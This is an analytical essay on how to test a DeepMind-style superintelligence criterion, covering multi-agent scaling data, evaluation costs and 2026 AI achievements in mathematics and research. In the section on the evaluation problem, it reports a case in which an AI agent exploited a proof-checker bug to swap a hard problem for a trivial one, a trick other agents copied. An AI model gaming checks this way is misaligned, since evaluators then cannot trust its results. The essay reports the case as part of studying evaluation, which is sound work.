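An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025, and four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent gave out and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a lead agent with debate.

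The single agent and the team had the same total budget of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The table gives average success rates, with the team's relative gain or loss.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
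| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| Fixing software problems | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read the news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. Any agent could see both the recipe and the inventory at once, but the teams gave them to separate agents. The agents then used up their budget reporting to each other.

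Teams whose agents never communicated did worst on five of the six sets of tasks, so coordination helped even where teams did worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already did well. Once it solved about 45% of the tasks, adding agents usually made the results worse, except on office work.

These losses are less of a problem for large groups than they appear. Kim and colleagues tested splitting a fixed amount of thinking among several agents, whereas every expert in the DeepMind group brings ten more years of work. The group may also leave a task to one person if that works best, so it would never do worse at Minecraft than its best player. The growth in coordination work is more relevant. The number of steps rose roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, from about 7 for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. However, they tested no more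 than nine agents, and nobody would organise 20,000 in the same way.

Several other experiments found that small teams work best.

- *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as agents join. In algebra and logic it only fell. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight, because the agents' lines of reasoning got in each other's way.
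- In *MECoBench* (2026), teams of one to five agents carried out physical tasks such as handling objects. Medium-sized teams did best, and the benefit of having a team was clearest when there were many objects.
- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the cost of developing web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This is evidence about cost only, since a larger team might still have built a better application.

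The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated $\lambda$ for AI agents directly, in an analysis that Clark summarises. Using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. A team of four needed twice as many tokens as a single agent to do equally well, but could finish in half the time because the four worked in parallel. Ord had hoped for a lower value, because it would have made runaway AI progress less likely.

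If that range held for very large groups, 20,000 expert-level copies would produce as much as 140 to 1,000 copies that lost nothing. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person and has one year, matching ten years of work by 20,000 human experts who lose nothing would take between 1.4 million and 400 million copies. If the human group suffers the same penalty, 20,000 copies are enough, so the meaning of "well-coordinated" can change the number of copies needed by a factor of as much as 20,000. Extra speed helps more than extra copies. At a hundred times human speed, between 52,000 and 4 million copies could match the experts who lose nothing.

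These figures are long extrapolations from small experiments. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, thinks they are too optimistic for hard problems, because extra agents mostly finish the same problems sooner and their benefit on harder ones shrinks very quickly. He also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew by only 60%. But the number of experiments also depends on available computing power, and one well-chosen experiment can be worth more than ten bad ones. OpenAI maintains that teams bring "higher intelligence" as well as speed to complex tasks that divide well.

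Organisation may also improve. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) reports having expected that people would need to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but now thinks newer models are learning to organise the work themselves. If so, measurements on models from 2025 overstate the penalty for the models of late 2026. Those measurements are less likely to mislead about which tasks divide well, since that depends mostly on the task.

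### Advantages that copies have over people

Genewein and colleagues argue that digital minds have advantages that should make large groups of them work better. The main advantages for coordination are instant replication, shared learning and very high-bandwidth communication. Experiments so far have not tested any of these three well.

Instant replication removes the need for training in Brooks's example. A developer can copy an agent's memory as well as its program, so the new agent knows everything the old one knew about the project. Genewein and colleagues also compare instant replication with the 18-fold increase in chip researchers. A company could start about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by pausing other work on its computers, or within weeks by installing new computers. Kim and colleagues compared teams of fixed size, so their results don't show how much a project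 gains from copying an experienced agent halfway through.

Identical models could in principle share what they learn by exchanging changes to their internal parameters, but mostly they do not yet do so. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, each agent had its own memory and sent the others written messages. They acknowledge that exchanging internal states directly could change their results. The penalty they measured therefore applies to agents that communicate in writing, as people do, but faster.

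Ord points out that agents can't see each other's full reasoning and have to rely on compressed summaries. But a single agent has the same problem on a long job. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, can keep a million tokens in context, and after that it has to work from a summary of what it did earlier. Teams may therefore compare better with single agents on very long projects, such as those that take people ten years, than on the short tasks in most experiments.

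Some practical evidence suggests that dividing the reading helps. Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, gave the same research task on a large collection of files to one agent and to a team. The team used 5.6 million tokens. The company estimated that the single agent would have needed about 300 million, almost all to reread its own notes. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because Doubleword is a vendor comparing two different models, and it projected the larger figure from a run that covered about 7% of the files.

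The programming software company Cursor divides its agents into planners, which split up the work, and workers, which write the code. The Decoder reports that Cursor attributes the benefit less to parallel work than to no agent having to remember both the overall goal and every detail. Human organisations have managers in large part for the same reason.

A drawback of replication is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) had identical agents vote on answers and found that the benefit of each additional agent soon fell almost to zero. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some cases this number keeps growing with the team, and in others it reaches a ceiling. The title refers to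 Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others pull too.

Using different models is not a reliable remedy. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on web research, teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Teams that debated as equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. Twenty thousand human experts differ in training, temperament and taste without anyone arranging it. For work that depends on many independent attempts, this variety could help more than the copies' better communication.

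### What neither people nor copies can hurry

Some steps take as long for a million copies as for one person. Genewein and colleagues mention chemical reactions and moving and assembling matter. An AI might think of a new drug in an afternoon, but someone still has to make it and test it. DeepMind researchers quoted by Clark expect AI scientists to run short of physical resources and experimental tests long before they run short of promising ideas.

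More resources can shorten some of these waits. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled over 43,000 people in their main Covid vaccine trial and knew within four months that the vaccine worked. With a tenth as many participants, they would have waited much longer for enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. But they couldn't have learned any sooner how long the protection lasts by adding participants.

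If a share $s$ of the human group's time goes to steps that nobody can hurry, an AI that does everything else instantly can be at most $1/s$ times as fast. A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible only if these steps take up no more than one of the group's ten years. A mathematical proof needs no waiting. A software project with two months of unavoidable user testing can be sped up at most 60-fold, and a drug project with six years of trials only about 1.7-fold.

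An AI could avoid some trials by making better choices. Suppose the human group takes ten years in total, including four testing a drug that fails and another four testing one that works. An AI that picks the second drug at the start still needs four years of trials, so it can be at most 2.5 times as fast. An accurate simulation of the human body would save far more time, but researchers would have to check it against real patients before trusting it.

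Many projects in medicine, ecology, agriculture and construction have the same problem, so no system could meet a strict speed requirement in virtually all domains. A better requirement would apply the tenfold speed-up only to the part of the work that can go faster. In the drug project with six years of trials, the AI would have to do the other four years of work in about five months, but the trials could still take six years.

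The same delays hold back the human experts. If everyone in a field is waiting for one experiment, 20,000 people may achieve hardly more than 200. The quality of their result is then easier to beat than you would expect from the size of the group. But an AI might find a clearly better drug and still fail the literal criterion because its trials took six years.

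## Whether the criterion can be tested

Nobody could run the DeepMind criterion as a test as written. Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks", which would take years and need an enormous amount of human work. They add that people might not recognise an ASI if they had one, especially if they gave it only mundane tasks.

### What a direct test would cost

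If an expert costs $150,000 a year, the group's 200,000 expert-years would cost $30 billion, excluding laboratories and computers. That would pay for one human result on one problem.

An ASI has to outperform the group "reliably", so evaluators would have to compare them on more than one problem. The report gives no figure for "reliably". If it means winning at least 90% of the time, and evaluators want to be 95% confident of that, the system needs to win 29 separate comparisons without a loss. A system that wins less than 90% of the time has a chance of less than $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$ of doing so, while for 28 wins the limit is $0.9^{28} \approx 0.052$, which is still above 5%. The 29 comparisons would require 580,000 experts and cost $870 billion. If the system loses once, it needs 45 wins out of 46.

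If "reliably" only means that the system wins more often than not, the test would require five wins in a row and cost $150 billion. Even a system that wins 95% of the time would have only a 23% chance of passing the stricter test, which requires it to win all 29 comparisons.

Evaluators already struggle to pay for much smaller comparisons. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a researcher at METR, considers 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. If each member worked 2,000 hours a year, the DeepMind group would spend 400 million hours on a single problem, 125,000 times as many.

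The human result would also arrive ten years late, when the AI it was meant for would be long obsolete. Later systems could still be tested against the same result, because the 2010 limit keeps the standard fixed. But the evaluators would have to keep the result secret, or it would end up in those systems' training data.

### An imaginary group with old technology

The criterion compares an AI with the best that a well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, and a real group would almost certainly do worse. If real experts with 2010 technology beat an AI, the AI isn't an ASI, because the ideal group would do at least as well. But if the AI beats them, critics can always say that the experts were badly organised.

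A large enough lead would answer the critics. If the AI's battery stored five times as much energy as the experts', few people would attribute the difference to how the experts organized their work. When the results are closer, evaluators can only approximate the best human effort. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience of the problems, paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and used the best of at least two attempts at each task. This is careful by present standards, but if the quality of attempts is normally distributed, the best of two is on average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.0 for the best of 20,000.

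Evaluators also cannot recreate the conditions of 2010 for today's experts. They could buy old computers and block access to later papers, but the experts would still remember the results of the past sixteen years. Merely knowing that CRISPR gene editing works would save a team of biologists a long search. Even removing current tools is difficult. The researchers in *TasteVal* could not use AI to design their experiments, but they used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the code.

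A test could let the experts use all of today's technology except advanced AI. A system that beat them would very probably also beat the same people with older tools. If the system lost, the result would be inconclusive, because the experts had more help than the criterion allows. A narrow win or loss would be weak evidence, because poor coordination makes a real group weaker than the one the criterion describes, while modern knowledge makes it stronger.

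### Too few tasks that take a decade

Most of the tasks used in METR's original time-horizon measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even one person would work about 20,000 hours in ten years, 2,500 times as long as an eight-hour task.

Long tasks are scarce even when they are far shorter than the years of work in the criterion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that evaluators more often guess how long people would take on long tasks than measure it. Partly for this reason, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. But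 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Estimates of how long work takes can be wrong even for short tasks. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours for tasks that took other experts 1.37 hours, an overestimate of 24%. Nobody knows how far off such estimates would be for a ten-year project.

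Evaluators could instead measure performance on shorter tasks and extrapolate. That requires a steady relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this relationship for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the relationship changes within the measured range, a projection 2,500 times beyond it is mostly guesswork. The projection would also leave out the effect of adding 19,999 colleagues.

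### Work that judges can't assess

Once both results exist, someone has to decide which is better. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that an evaluator can certify only the differences it can detect. In one experiment the paper cites, scores changed when researchers replaced the judge but kept the same answers. In another, AI judges gave higher marks to systems whose mistakes resembled their own. The paper also repeats a standard warning that tests show only the minimum a system can do. A system may fail at a task it could do because the evaluators prompted it badly, or because someone trained it to imitate a weaker model.

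Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. An inspector who couldn't design an aircraft can still measure how much fuel it burns, and a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) adds that experts who can't solve a problem can often identify a wrong answer, which is enough to estimate a system's accuracy.

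Suppose each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the system is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the answer the expert ruled out. If it picks the ruled-out answer on 5% of the questions, it is wrong on about 15% of them, and this estimate doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers.

A ten-year project is rarely as easy to grade as a multiple-choice question. Experts may find no mistakes in either of two plans for a pension system, and it may take forty years to find out which works better. The difficulty of judging results is a small obstacle to testing the criterion in mathematics and much of engineering, but a serious one in law, history and public policy. A criterion about virtually all domains can't leave out those last three fields, because they are too large a part of human activity.

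### How many domains are enough

Since the report sets no cut-off for "virtually all" domains, evaluators would have to choose one. They could then test a random sample of domains instead of every one. If the cut-off is 95%, they could be 95% confident that a system meets it after the system passes in all of 59 randomly chosen domains. A system below the cut-off would pass in all 59 with a probability of less than $0.95^{59}$, which is just under 0.05. With 29 problems in each domain, the test would need 1,711 human results, which would cost $51 trillion, roughly two-fifths of the world's annual economic output.

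A much cheaper version of the test would use one problem from each of 29 fields and cost $870 billion. Twenty-nine wins would show that the system beats the experts on at least 90% of problems overall. But the test couldn't distinguish a system that loses occasionally in every field from one that always loses in a tenth of them, and only the first is a good candidate for ASI.

Random selection also requires a list of domains to choose from. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 research projects for testing AI, uses 11 scientific domains, one of which is "medicine and biostatistics". A hospital would divide that domain into dozens of specialities, which would then make up most of the list. The benchmark leaves out law and the arts, and it still took more than 31,000 hours to build, about 16 years of work for one person.

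### The evaluation problem and four substitutes

Genewein and colleagues treat all this as part of a wider "evaluation problem", which could itself slow down AI progress. Advanced AI systems quickly reach the top of any fixed benchmark. They also find flaws in automatic scoring, because engineers design it for the behaviour they expect. In one case study that the report describes, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. (Some of the others objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.)

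The report lists four kinds of test that remain informative beyond the level of human experts. None of them compares an AI system with the expert group, so they are more useful for comparing AI systems with each other than for applying the criterion.

Contests between AI systems already work for chess programs, whose ratings keep rising long after people have stopped being useful opponents. A contest would show which of two systems is stronger, but it would allow a comparison with the DeepMind group only if one system's strength relative to that group were already known, and no system's is. Much valuable work, such as curing a disease, also has no opponent.

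AI systems could provide an endless supply of new test problems by setting them for one another. But a problem can be very hard without being informative. One system can multiply two very large primes and give another the product to factor. The answer is easy to check and the problem can be made as hard as anyone likes, but it measures only one skill. Designing good tests takes judgement that models still seem to lack. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

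Compression tests measure how briefly a system can describe some data without losing anything. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can generate them, so a system that recognises pi can replace the digits with that program. Compressing well requires finding patterns, so success would be good evidence of a general ability to find them, and no human has to grade the result. It would not show that the system can run a laboratory or negotiate a treaty, and nobody knows how to convert saved bits into expert-years.

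Indirect measures such as economic productivity cover many domains at once and reflect whether the work is useful, but they also reflect price, regulation and the number of copies in use. A cheap, mediocre assistant with a billion users could raise productivity more than an ASI that its owner keeps in one building. High productivity is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the criterion, though a failure to produce anything of value after years of wide use would be stronger evidence that it doesn't.

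### A statistical version

An older proposal keeps human experts as the standard and specifies some of the numbers that the DeepMind criterion lacks. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes six levels of AI, the highest of which is superintelligence. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use.) Evaluators divide tasks into families and give each result a quality score between 0 and 1. In each family, they compare the AI with an "expert ensemble" that works under the same constraints:

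$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

- $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average scores of the AI and the experts in that family.
- $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between them from task to task.
- $n$ is the number of tasks in the family.
- $m$ is the standardised margin. Chojecki suggests that the AI should pass a family if $m$ is at least 2.

Suppose the AI averages 0.80 and the experts 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 25 tasks, the margin is the lead of 0.06 divided by a standard error of 0.04, or 1.5, and the AI fails. With 100 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.02, so the same lead gives a margin of 3 and the AI passes. The margin therefore measures how sure the evaluators can be that the AI is ahead, not the size of its lead, and even a trivial lead would pass with enough tasks.

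Coverage is the share of families that the AI passes, and it has to be at least 0.95. An AI that passes 44 of 50 families has a coverage of 0.88 and fails, since it needs 48. (The formal condition is stricter still and requires every family to pass. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder".)

Such a narrow failure could easily be due to chance. If a system truly led in all 50 families by three standard errors each, random variation would still push its measured margin below two standard errors in about 16% of them. It would then pass only about 42 families, for a coverage of 0.84. Adding more tasks to each family would solve this, but every additional task needs another human result.

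The method doesn't specify how many experts are in an ensemble or how long they work, and it even allows the best existing AI system to replace them. If evaluators used the DeepMind group as the ensemble, testing 50 families with the minimum of five tasks each would cost $7.5 trillion. The scale also requires a superintelligence to keep improving itself, so a system could outperform every expert group on Earth and still not reach the top level. The paper is theoretical, with no actual tasks and only invented results. It is useful for the DeepMind criterion mainly because it requires evaluators to state the margin and the coverage before the test starts.

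### Problems with a record of human effort

The most practical substitute is to give an AI problems that people have already worked on and look up how much effort they spent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon by timing experts on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI systems. For larger projects, effort can be estimated from payrolls and grant records. An AI that wrote a better operating system than IBM's OS/360 would have outdone a project of about 5,000 person-years, one-fortieth of the DeepMind group's effort, and the comparison would not require hiring any programmers. Any project that people finished before 2010 also satisfies the limit on their technology.

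If a test uses solved problems, the AI may have read the solutions. Unsolved problems avoid this, and commenters on *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discuss using them as tests. Each batch can be used only once, because later models may learn the answers in training, but several models can attempt it on the same day.

Often the only record of the effort spent on an unsolved problem is the number of years since someone posed it. If thirty mathematicians have each spent a tenth of their time on a conjecture for fifty years, they have put in 150 expert-years, less than a thousandth of the DeepMind group's effort. A famous problem may have received far more attention than that, but few mathematicians record how many hours they spend on a problem.

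Testing an AI only on unsolved problems also overstates its ability relative to people, because these are the problems that people failed to solve. Suppose people and an AI can each solve half of a set of 100 problems, and chance determines which half. The AI solves 25 of the 50 problems that people left unsolved, and fails on 25 of the 50 that they solved. A test that used only the unsolved problems would make the AI look clearly better than human experts, even though each can solve the same number. The bias gets worse if the developer announces the AI's successes but not its failures.

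Evaluators introduce a further bias when they choose tasks that are easy to score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reproduces METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. Software can score all the tasks, none involves other autonomous agents, and very few carry a penalty for a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. Zhou and colleagues started with over 1,300 ideas for research projects and kept 60, after revising or excluding those they could not score reliably.

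This kind of selection may matter a lot. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 times those that OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those at Google. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the companies measured, rather than from the choice of tasks.

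Even careful records of human time are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the times of successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raises the AI systems' time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which the horizons double changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such records are therefore better for following a trend than for deciding whether a system has crossed a fixed threshold, which is what the DeepMind criterion requires.

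Evaluators could remove much of the bias by using projects that people have finished but not yet published. A research group at the end of a five-year project could give them the original question, the starting data and a record of everyone's hours. The AI couldn't have read the answer, and the comparison would include human successes. The evaluators would also have to choose the projects in advance and report every attempt. Most of these projects would be far too small to represent the DeepMind group. Even ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN with about 3,000 scientific authors, would provide at most 30,000 expert-years in a decade, less than a sixth of what the criterion requires.

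## How the AI systems of 2026 measure up

No AI system has competed against 20,000 experts, so the systems of 2026 can only be judged on work where there is some record of the effort people put in. An AI shows depth in a domain if it has done something that a large group of experts would have needed years to do. Its coverage depends on the number of domains in which it shows that depth.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

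AI's deepest results so far are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

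On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as splitting the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The proof implies that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast method can do it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. That is further evidence against a broad abstraction barrier, at least in this field. Aaronson also describes OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computation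 with very little memory.

Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case of Kakeya until 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day.

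The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Bernhard Riemann had conjectured in 1859 that the fluctuations in the number of primes obey a very precise limit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. By the next day, the Lean community had "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

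Alpöge guided the search, so the Riemann proof shows what a person and an AI can do together, whereas the DeepMind criterion tests the AI system alone. A group of experts would probably have written a proof that people can follow. This one has 17 million lines, which would take 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

### Would the expert group have solved these problems?

Nobody has counted the hours that people spent on the Riemann hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture, so the table uses guesses. These are an average of 50 full-time mathematicians for the first and 30 full-time computer scientists for the second. Each number represents the combined effort of many people who each spent a small part of their career on the problem.

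A simple rule turns past effort into a rough forecast. Suppose experts have put an amount of work $E$ into a problem without solving it, and that this is the only clue to its difficulty. The chance that a further amount $F$ will solve it is then about

$$P = \frac{F}{E + F}$$

Doing the same amount of work again would have a 50% chance of success. The last three rows apply the rule to the DeepMind group, using different values of $\lambda$ for the output that people lose by working together.

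| | Riemann hypothesis | Unique Games Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Years open | 167 | 24 |
| Assumed full-time experts | 50 | 30 |
| Expert-years | 8,350 | 720 |
| Share of the group's 200,000 expert-years | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Group's chance of a proof, $\lambda = 1$ | 96% | Over 99% |
| Group's chance of a proof, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 84% | 98% |
| Group's chance of a proof, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 54% | 91% |

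The group would probably have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and it would have had a better than even chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann estimate depends heavily on the guess about past effort. If 500 mathematicians had worked on the problem full-time since 1859, the middle estimate would fall from 84% to 49%.

If the group would also have found a proof, the AI's advantage is speed rather than a better result, because both proofs would be correct. Real research communities failed for 24 and 167 years, so even a much larger and better organised one would probably have needed several years. The AI could also build on everything mathematicians published after 2010, which the group would not have.

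Reliability is a bigger problem for the claim that AI meets the criterion in mathematics. OpenAI's model made no announced progress on more than 3,600 of its roughly 4,000 problems. Even if the expert group would have failed at all 372 problems on which the model did make progress, the group would beat the model on more problems than it lost if it solved 373 of the rest, or about one in ten. The group would have 20,000 experts and ten years for each problem, and few open problems have received even a hundred expert-years of work, so it would probably solve far more than that.

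The model mostly had only one prompt per problem, however, and further attempts will get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. In two years, the same budget would pay for 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt had an independent 9.3% chance of success, 16 attempts would solve 79% of the problems. The true figure would be lower, because the problems left unsolved after the first attempt are harder on average.

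AI has therefore surpassed what actual research fields achieved on several famous problems, and it almost certainly meets the speed requirement on those. It very probably doesn't yet outperform the DeepMind group across mathematics as a whole. It has also mostly answered questions that people had already asked, whereas researchers in a field spend much of their time working out which questions are worth asking.

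### Software and AI research

In software, the longest measured tasks are still far too short to test the criterion directly. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models have reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about one hour. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the number of months until the horizon reached $H$ hours would be

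$$t = 3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{27}\right)$$

A working year is about 2,000 hours, 74 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings. The table compares the current rate with a doubling every seven months, the trend METR (2026) gives for its original 2019 to 2025 data.

| One person's working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
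| One year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 67 months |

At the current rate, AI would reach one year of work in September 2028 and ten years in September 2029. Even the 2.3-fold error in the starting point that ErnestScribbler considered would move each date by only about four months. A change in the doubling time would move them much more, as the last column shows.

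Human times for the long tasks are also mostly estimates. In the suite that METR introduced in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR's staff estimated the times for the other 26. Fithian therefore recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside any time horizon, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

Even a measured horizon of 20,000 hours would not show that an AI had outperformed the expert group, for several reasons.

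- The AI would succeed in only half of its attempts, which is not reliable by any ordinary standard.
- A success means that the AI completed the task, and its result need not be better than a person's.
- The tasks are mostly software with answers that a program can check.
- Ten years of work by one person is one part in 20,000 of what the group puts in.

The formula gives January 2034 if the group's 400 million working hours are treated as a single task, but there is no human time to compare with the AI's result because nobody has ever done that much work alone. A horizon of that length also wouldn't show whether thousands of copies of the AI could work together.

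Some finished projects better show the depth of AI systems' work. Cotra mentions that AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The conversion of Bun's 500,000 lines of code in under two weeks is on a similar scale. All three jobs were well specified, and the agents could learn from existing browsers and compilers for the first two. A working compiler is impressive, but 20,000 programmers working on nothing else for ten years could produce a far better one.

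### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI systems do less well on everyday research than on benchmark tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often such agents finish the work without human help, and the figures are given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

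| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run models for users. Both are parts of the same job at the same company, so capabilities are uneven even within AI research.

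These percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizon, if we assume that the odds of success fall by the same factor whenever task length doubles and place each band at its geometric midpoint. By this estimate, the agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2.2 hours in October, compared with 27 hours in METR's tests. The estimate for March is about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling roughly every five months.

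Progress looks much slower at a higher standard of reliability. By the same calculation, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time was about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Naam similarly estimates about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and finds that this length has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. If it started at 12 minutes and doubled every 3.6 months, it would take four years to reach 2,000 hours.

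OpenAI warns that researchers may now delegate different tasks to agents than they did in March. If the tasks are harder, the agents have improved more than the table shows. Some tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Estimates extrapolated from two percentages are unreliable, but these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2 and 27 hours.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are the nearest thing to a comparison with a group of experts. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of this acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail because Anthropic redacted more than half of the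 evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

To double its output by hiring, a research organisation would need about 2.5 times as many researchers if $\lambda$ is 0.75, and four times as many if it is 0.5. AI that doubled the output of an organisation with 2,000 researchers would be equivalent to hiring 3,000 to 6,000 more. That is a large group but well short of 20,000, and the AI works alongside people who direct it.

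Researchers at OpenAI value their agents somewhat less. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff produces as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its output by about 1.3 to 1.7, depending on $\lambda$.

### Judgement and open-ended work

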